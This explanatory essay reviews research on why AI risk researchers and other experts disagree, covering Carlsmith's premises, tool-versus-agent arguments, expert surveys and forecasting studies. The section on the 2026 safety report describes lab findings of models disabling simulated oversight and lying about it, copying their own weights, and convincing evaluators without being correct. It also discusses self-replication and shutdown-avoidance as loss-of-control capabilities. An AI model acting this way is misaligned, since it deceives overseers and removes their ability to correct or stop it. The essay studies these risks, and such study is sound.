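Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed this point about incentives in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents have two advantages over tools. They are more useful, because a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. They can also become more intelligent, because a system that learns to choose actions can learn to choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. If this second claim, about capability, is correct,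 agents would outcompete tools even if customers were happy to wait.

Karnofsky had already heard a version of the competition argument, in which rival teams race to build agents for the sake of power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore the institute's safety theory, and that the sensible response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

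The most detailed alternative came from Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that AI could automate AI research and reach superintelligent performance in all areas. But he expected this to happen through "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, including building new services. He thought a single general agent would add little to what these services already provided.

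Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but training it hard for quality and efficiency would lead it to use all that knowledge for translating the text and none for gaining money or surviving. Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to make the same point in general. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a very high level can go with a small goal that has a deadline, and such a goal gives a system little reason to preserve itself after the deadline.

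Drexler distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. In markets and battles, the need for speed can push people to hand tactical control to machines even when it is risky. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice, so the pressure to give up control is weaker. He still saw risks in services, which could strengthen bad actors, make addictive products, or help someone build the dangerous agents he considered unnecessary.

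Since 2019, developers have mostly behaved as Branwen expected. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe agents that can plan as "a major focus of recent development." Companies now sell general-purpose models both as chatbots that answer questions and as agents that act, using different software around the models for each. Karnofsky's distinction between calculating and executing still applies to that software, but a forecast that companies would build only systems that calculate would have been wrong.

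The spread of agents does not settle the argument about goals. A coding agent acts on its own, as Branwen predicted, but if it stops once it has fixed an error, its task is as bounded as one of Drexler's services. To argue that widespread agents will lead to dangerous ones, risk researchers still need the premise that some agents will have longer-term goals that their designers did not intend.

### Carlsmith's six premises

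In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the whole argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization.

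Carlsmith calls the systems in question APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, they make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and those models represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability | Mainly about | Final result if this premise alone were certain |
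|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | Capability | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Incentives | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Goals, and partly incentives | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Goals and precautions | 7.9% |
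| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Capability and human response | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values | 5.4% |

The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514, or about 5%

If the first premise were certain, we would divide by 0.65 and get 7.9%. Someone who is sure that APS systems are coming and accepts the other five figures would therefore still think catastrophe unlikely. If the second premise were also certain, the result would be 9.9%. Certainty about the third or fifth premise alone would raise the result more than certainty about the first.

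Lowering the first premise changes the result much more than raising it does. Cutting it from 65% to 5%, with the other premises unchanged, reduces the result to 0.4%. A low capability forecast is therefore enough to explain why someone is not worried, but whether someone with a high forecast is worried also depends on the other premises. Two people who are both certain of the first premise can reach estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of eight. One who accepts the rest of Carlsmith's figures gets 7.9%, and one who halves the third, fourth and fifth gets about 1%.

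Carlsmith's reasons for the later figures have little to do with raw capability. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialized systems might do the work instead, much as Drexler proposed. On the third, he thinks that training systems against visible power-seeking might help a lot and that testing would reveal many problems. On the fourth, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from disempowering everyone.

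However, the premises are not fully independent. Carlsmith says that 50 years is a long time to learn how to control what systems aim for, and that rapid progress would leave less time to learn from failures. Someone who expects APS systems in five years should probably raise the third and fifth figures as well as the first. The 7.9% comes from changing only the first figure, so it understates how much a forecast of fast progress would raise the overall estimate.

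He also warns readers not to rely on the exact number. Low and high estimates for the premises gave him results from about 1% to about 40%. Long chains of premises can lower the result, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also notes that the people he discusses these issues with most are heavily selected for being concerned about them.

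In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the premises, but a higher capability forecast alone could not have raised the estimate that far in this calculation, because setting the first premise to 100% gives only 7.9%. Either he raised his figures for some later premises, or he gave more weight to scenarios outside the six premises.

### Loss of control in the 2026 safety report

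The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 discusses many of the same topics, using evidence from real models. Bengio and colleagues list capabilities that a system might need to escape control: carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, recognizing when someone is testing it, getting around monitoring, and copying itself to other computers.

Researchers had seen early forms of several of these in laboratories. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems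 could not cause loss of control, partly because they could not work alone for long enough.

That last limit was changing quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of tasks agents could handle on their own had doubled every seven months, on average, since 2019. The report's account of the other conditions depends less on how capable models were in February.

One of those conditions is a propensity to use the capabilities harmfully. Someone could direct a system to undermine control, but the more common concern is that training produces goals nobody intended. This can happen when training rewards an imperfect substitute for the real aim. In one experiment, training on human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. It can also happen when a system learns the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers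 trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location.

These experiments support the premise that an AI system can end up with the wrong goal, but not the further claim that it would seek power, since an agent that walks to the wrong place does not try to avoid being switched off. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise treats power-seeking as a separate claim from misalignment. Bengio and colleagues say there is still too little evidence to tell whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would grow into a risk of losing control.

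The remaining condition is the setting in which people use the system. Bengio and colleagues ask how critical the systems connected to the AI are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot has few opportunities to copy itself, while an agent with a cloud-computing account has many. Designers and customers make these choices, which are a familiar subject in human-centered AI. But Bengio and colleagues also expect competition to push companies toward wider permissions and weaker safeguards, so they do not assume that companies will adopt good designs.

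### Building a tool on purpose

Some risk researchers accept most of the argument above and conclude that developers should build tools instead of agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) objects to the industry's pursuit of agents that can do almost anything a person can. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

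They think it could help human scientists, check the actions that other AI agents propose and block dangerous ones, and help people work out how to build superintelligence more safely. The second use assumes that companies will keep building agents, so they are not predicting that AI will stay a tool. LawZero, the nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio leads this research, divides agency into three things that come in degrees: intelligence, goal-directedness, and the means to affect the world. It wants to limit the last two while increasing intelligence.

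In July 2026, the project published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It describes two requirements for training the part of the system that makes predictions. The first is that the training data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true." The system then treats a person's statement that they want to survive as a fact about that person to explain, rather than a pattern to imitate. The second, "consequence invariance," is that training must never score an answer by what happens after someone uses it. Training on user approval breaks this rule because it rewards answers for their effect on the user.

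A separate guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the system answers with the chance if it doesn't. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 3%, the odds would roughly triple and the natural log-odds would rise by about 1.1. The system withholds the answer if the rise exceeds a limit set in advance.

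To pass this check, a predictor with a hidden aim would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions. Suppose a harmful scheme needs 20 particular answers to be wrong in the same direction, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong that way by accident. If the errors were independent, all 20 would occur together once in 100 billion billion cases. Real errors can share a cause, such as a flaw in the data, so the paper's proof has to assume that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not steer toward them.

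This answers part of Yudkowsky's 2012 objection. He had asked for mathematics instead of reassuring English, and had worried about systems that choose answers for their effect on the reader, which consequence invariance forbids. People still cannot check some answers, although the system can also return the statements behind an estimate. The paper also does not answer Branwen's argument, since a company that wants work done may still prefer an agent.

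The progress so far is theoretical. The paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts but no finished method. Its safety argument does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and it measures danger by what the training data imply, so it could miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. The nonprofit LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that its team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions and is now researching agentic extensions, whose safety the argument does not establish.

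The Scientist AI proposal from Bengio's group weakens the claim that capability forecasts divide the two fields. The group expects very powerful AI and fears losing control of it, yet wants to build something that Shneiderman might call a supertool. They disagree with him about what makes a system a tool. Shneiderman considers any computer a tool already and thinks the designer's job is to give its user good controls. Bengio's group considers a system a tool only if its training has left it without goals of its own, which a user may be unable to tell from the screen.

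## Surveys and analyses of debate on what divides the experts

Shneiderman and Bengio's group are only a few people, so their writings can't show how common their combinations of views are. Surveys and large collections of interviews cover more people, but none of the samples below represents human-centered AI researchers. One consists mostly of machine-learning researchers, another of podcast guests, and a third of American adults and the staff of a single AI company. These samples can show what divides people over AI in general, but that helps explain the disagreement between human-centered AI and AI risk researchers only if the same things divide the two fields.

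### A survey of 111 AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on risk. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and a few LinkedIn contacts. About 10% responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship program in AI safety that also funded the survey.

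Field based the survey questions on 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. He used a language model to extract the main objections and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

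| Statement (some shortened) | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers, mean | Academics, mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
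| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 0.76 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 0.15 |

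The groups differ most on whether people overstate the risks, but this is the disagreement itself, not a reason for it. Among the possible reasons, they differ most over the off switch, then over how far away AGI is and whether existing methods can produce it. The answers about AGI concern capabilities and timing, so they fit the claim that different forecasts explain the disagreement. The off switch is harder to classify because it could fail through the system's capabilities or through people's inattention or over-reliance.

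The gap over self-preservation drives is much narrower. Half of all respondents expected such drives to emerge, and the academics leaned that way too. An academic who expects advanced AI to protect itself might still not worry, because such AI seems distant or because someone could switch it off. On this reading, these experts disagree more about when advanced AI will arrive and whether people could control it than about what goals it would have.

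There are too few safety researchers to be sure of this. The published shares for the four career groups (66.3%, 16.3%, 9.3% and 8.1%) correspond to 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, so apparently only eight respondents described themselves as safety researchers. All nine of that group's means are multiples of 1/7 (1.86 is 13/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. One of the seven switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would move the group's mean by 0.57, more than the gap on self-preservation.

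If we assume that answers vary as much within each group as in the whole sample, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.0 points for the gaps on timing and the off switch, and ±0.8 for the gap on self-preservation. The survey is therefore decent evidence that the groups differ on timing and the off switch, but the true gap on self-preservation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.2 points. It might be as large as the gap on timing.

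### "Tool" and "agent" beliefs

Field also found two clusters of beliefs. People in the "AI as controllable tool" cluster believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that others overstate the risks, and they tend to want AGI sooner. People in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster expect self-preservation drives to emerge and think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

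The "tool" cluster is a poor description of human-centered AI, even though the clusters' names suggest the two fields. Shneiderman says that every computer is just a tool, but he also wants independent oversight and a report of every failure. The clusters are also loose, because Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must have held a mixture of "tool" and "agent" beliefs.

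Nor can the correlations show which belief comes first, because liking or disliking the technology may shape what people expect of it.

Field suggests another explanation, that some skeptics do not know the research. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn these terms on the job.

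A small experiment within the survey tested whether reading about the dangers changes people's minds. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics just need to hear the arguments. However, the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

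### How the questions shape the answers

The statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a judgment about priorities. Two people who both expect AGI in 30 years could respond to it differently if one thinks preparation should start now and the other thinks it can wait. They would seem to disagree about timing even though their forecasts are identical. Field's other question about timing asked when people should build AGI, not when they will, so the survey has no dated forecasts, the evidence most needed to assess the claim.

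The off-switch statement is also poorly worded. Someone who thinks turning an AI off would work nearly every time should still disagree that we can "always just" do it. The safety researchers' very low mean of 1.29 may therefore partly reflect a literal reading of "always".

All nine statements come from reactions to arguments about existential risk, so respondents could not rate the dangers that human-centered researchers study most, such as over-reliance and lost skills. Some respondents objected in the free-text questions. One wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another named slow harms to society, such as fake news and rising inequality. Such people may look like skeptics in their responses to the statement about overstated catastrophic risks, even though AI worries them, and the same might be true of many human-centered researchers.

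To test the claim directly, researchers would ask people from both fields when they expect AI to have particular abilities and what safety work they would fund. They would then ask what those people would fund if the other field's forecast were correct. If different forecasts explain the disagreement, the two fields' funding choices should nearly swap.

### Arguments from a podcast

Interviews avoid some of these problems because speakers choose their own words. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features long interviews, often about science and technology. The paper was first released in 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately extracted arguments from summaries of what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third model compared the results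 and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, each with its supporting premises.

The models sorted the premises into five types. Most of the examples come from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence.

- Factual, about what is or was the case. LeCun said that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history.
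- Forecast, about what will happen. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually.
- Causal, about what leads to what. LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them.
- Definitional, about what counts as what. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.
- Evaluative, about what is good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said that real human interaction is preferable to interaction with AI.

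Speakers often leave premises unstated, especially evaluative ones, so the models also added any missing premises that an argument needed to make sense. They then compared each optimistic argument on a topic with each pessimistic one, even if the two guests had never met.

A disagreement between two arguments is a "root" if it does not depend on any other, and "derivative" if it would disappear once a root was resolved. The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy. The three roots are whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four derive from the disagreement about gradual growth, including whether engineers can make AI safe by steady improvement, as they did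 with jet engines.

Five of the seven disagreements would therefore disappear if the experts all expected gradual progress. LeCun and Yampolskiy would still disagree about whether people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues repeated the comparison for thousands of pairs of arguments about existential risk, jobs and human relationships. The table shows the share of root disagreements of each type. The figure in brackets is the share expected if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it. The last row combines two types and was calculated by subtracting the others from 100%.

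| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values and definitions | 15% (22%) | 7% (18%) | 40% (30%) |

About two thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about causes or forecasts, and only 11% are about values alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion. This is evidence that differences in values are not the main thing dividing optimists and pessimists about existential risk.

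It is weaker evidence that the experts differ mainly in their capability forecasts. Any prediction counts as a forecast here, including LeCun's prediction that people will have AI assistants to screen out manipulative messages. Some causal disputes, such as whether a self-modifying system could hide pieces of its code elsewhere, are partly about capabilities. But people who expect the same technology could still disagree on many causal questions, such as whether good systems could stop rogue ones. Causal disputes are also the largest group, so agreement on capabilities would probably leave much of this debate unresolved.

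Catalogs of the arguments on each side also suggest that optimists and pessimists disagree about AI's goals as well as its capabilities. Among optimists, ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a capability forecast. Others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas human drives evolved. The pessimists' arguments were mostly about loss of control, and twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans.

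Values and definitions matter more in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, argued that conversational AI can measurably reduce loneliness. Huberman did not dispute the measurements but doubted that an artificial partner provides the same good as a human one, a disagreement that better forecasts would not settle. Causal questions are still the most common type in this debate. The debate contains only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the extra share of disputes over values and definitions could be due to chance.

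Companionship is closer than extinction to the usual subjects of human-centered AI, because it concerns how a system affects its users. The figures for existential risk may therefore understate how much values divide the two fields. The debate about relationships also has less direct conflict, with only 26% of opposing pairs reaching incompatible conclusions, compared with 82% on existential risk.

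### How far to trust the podcast results

Two doctoral students checked the models' extraction of arguments by writing out the arguments in 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewing the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, after improvements to the method, they fully accepted 196 of 200 and found no invented content.

This is good evidence that the models can identify the arguments in a summary. But other language models wrote the summaries, and extracting arguments is easier than deciding whether a disagreement is factual or a forecast. For example, the models classified the dispute over whether past countermeasures apply to an existential disaster as factual, although it could equally count as a forecast. Enough such borderline cases could change the shares in the table.

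The margins of error are probably also too narrow. The 7,526 conflicting pairs on existential risk come from fewer than 200 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allow for this by resampling conclusions, but some guests contributed several conclusions, which are unlikely to be independent of one another.

Koçak and colleagues chose the podcast because one host asks many guests similar questions, usually for two or three hours, which gives them time to explain their reasoning. But one person selected the guests and steered the conversations. The sample includes many prominent technologists and entrepreneurs, and the researchers attribute the large number of factual and causal premises to the show's scientific focus. A podcast about ethics or design might have produced more disputes over values.

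Comparing optimists with pessimists on the same topic also misses disagreements over which topic deserves attention, which may account for much of the divide between the two fields. The roboticist Sergey Levine said that today's risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from overly capable systems. Many human-centered researchers could say the same. The models labeled this conclusion optimistic on existential risk and pessimistic on reliability, so a worry about AI counts as optimism in the analysis of existential risk.

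The method also does not separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about what counts as good evidence, a limitation that Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, dismissed arguments for existential risk as untestable. These figures therefore cannot show how much distrust of long theoretical arguments contributes to the disagreement.

### Expectations inside and outside an AI company

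*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, comparing American adults with its own staff. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives sample sizes of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. The survey asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. It asked respondents to consider only what was technically possible, whether or not anyone would use AI that way. This separates capability from adoption, which Field's statements did not do.

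Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. People can therefore agree about what AI can do now and still disagree about what it will be able to do. If the same is true of researchers in the two fields, showing a skeptical human-centered researcher what current systems can do may not change their forecast much.

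The share of the public expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery also rose quickly, reaching 44% when the polling company repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The public sample came from an opt-in online panel. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the published percentages exclude them. Including them would lower the August figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. They may be better informed because they use the newest models every day, but their employer benefits if its technology succeeds.

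Insiders and outsiders also differ beyond Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI experts and the public have very different expectations about jobs, the economy and healthcare. Stanford HAI is the university's institute for human-centered AI, but this comparison also doesn't show how two groups of experts differ.

The part of the Anthropic survey closest to the claim is about unemployment. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was almost the same in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues found that the groups drew similar conclusions from different forecasts. If the claim is right, the same pattern should appear between human-centered AI and AI risk research. But people can agree about how automation affects jobs and still disagree about whether an AI system would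 resist being switched off.

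## Forecasting studies of how much different expectations explain

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 participants, half of them skeptical of catastrophe and half concerned about it, argued about AI risk and said what evidence would change their minds. Field's respondents, by comparison, spent less than five minutes reading about the dangers of AI. A version of the report appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

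### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. All 11 had earlier put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

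The skeptics are at best a stand-in for human-centered AI researchers. They are skilled at forecasting, mostly of geopolitical events a year or two away, and the project collected their predictions, not their views on how to design or study AI. The institute also chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of their disagreement reflects recruitment, and the useful evidence is about what explains the disagreement.

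The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants read background material, debated on a forum, and had a call every two weeks in which a skeptic and a concerned participant tried to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

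The two groups barely converged. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, not to the debate. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. The medians differed by a factor of about 170, and the means (0.46% and 23.8%) by about 50.

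Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments does not seem to explain the disagreement. In a survey afterward, each group's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other group's own list. These skeptics knew the main arguments and stayed unconvinced, whereas Field had suggested that some skeptics do not know the research.

### How to measure a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each participant's probability of catastrophe had to be if the event did not happen.

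Their first measure, the "value of information", is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Write C for the event and U for the catastrophe. The measure compares a new estimate p with the old estimate q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is zero if the estimate stays the same, and it grows as the two estimates move apart. The value of information is the average of D over the two possible answers:

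P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

In the report's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it does not, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is:

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045

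Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice. The question about AI copying itself is worth about 2% of that, which makes it a good crux by the project's standards.

The most informative 2030 question for each group was about other people's opinions. For the concerned group, it was whether leading alignment researchers would become much less worried, which would give the median participant 2.4% as much information as a perfect answer. For the skeptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the figure was 1.15%. Most skeptics said that a change in alignment researchers' views would not change their own at all.

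A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The question that scored highest on it was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to replicate on their own, can acquire resources, and can avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. This question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

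The report works through one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of such a finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if there is such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if there is not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging their odds gives a joint 22.2% chance of the finding, so the expected gap is:

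0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale learning the answer would reduce the disagreement by 5.35%. Yael and Blake would move closer only if METR did not find these abilities, because Yael would then worry less. If METR did find them, Yael's estimate would rise far more than Blake's and they would disagree more.

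The 5% figure covers one event and averages in the likely case that the event never happens, so it does not show that capability forecasts explain only 5% of the disagreement. A skeptic's expected change also has to be small, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise that estimate to 1%.

A capability trajectory combines many such events, and the project did not test combinations. Ezra Karger, one of its leaders, acknowledged this in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion possible combinations of answers, too many to ask anyone about. Several surprises in the same direction might change minds much more than any one of them. Karger also knew of no good data on whether people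 can predict how new evidence will change their own views.

### Supposing the event happens

The conditional estimates test the claim more directly. If different forecasts cause the disagreement, the two groups' estimates should be much closer when both assume the same advance has happened. The table gives each group's median answers for five advances in AI by 2030.

| Supposed event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned, skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned, skeptics | Ratio of the two risks |
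|---|---|---|---|
| None (estimates at the start) | | 25%, 0.10% | 250 |
| AI solves novel math problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 167 |
| AI writes better AI-writing software and deploys it, unasked | 10%, 2% | 30%, 0.21% | 143 |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | 20%, 5% | 25%, 0.20% | 125 |
| The computing needed for top results in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15%, 2% | 32%, 0.30% | 107 |
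| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1.0% | 25 |

For four of the five, the groups would still differ by a factor of more than 100. The METR finding would narrow the gap much more, raising the median skeptic's estimate tenfold to 1% and leaving the concerned group's at 25%. The skeptics often said they wanted real demonstrations instead of theory, and their answers support this. But even if the groups agreed about these dangerous abilities, they would still disagree widely about what follows from them. Most of these answers took people about ten minutes each, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

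The concerned and skeptical groups made very different forecasts of economic growth, but participants disagreed about what rapid growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics' was 2%. Every concerned participant gave a higher chance than every skeptic. Ten participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI. Others reasoned that AI could only produce that much growth if people had learned to control it.

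### Matching people and displacing them

Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The survey defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, in the judgment of a panel of economists. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

Imagine one person who holds the skeptics' median views and another who holds the concerned group's, and assume that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe. Their estimates of the risk if powerful AI arrives are:

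Skeptic: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%

Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 22.7%

They still differ by a factor of 170. The skeptic would have to give powerful AI about a 0.5% chance, rather than 90%, for that forecast to explain the whole gap.

These two people are imaginary, however, and multiplying or dividing a group's medians does not reliably give the group's median view. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of powerful AI at 90%, 50% and 4%, and the risk if it arrives at 2%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, and their product is 25%. But the forecasters' own overall risks are 1.8%, 25% and 3.6%, with a median of 3.6%. Similarly, in the project's data, the skeptics' median chances of a bad outcome from AI in three successive periods add up to about 40%, while their median for the three periods together is 30%.

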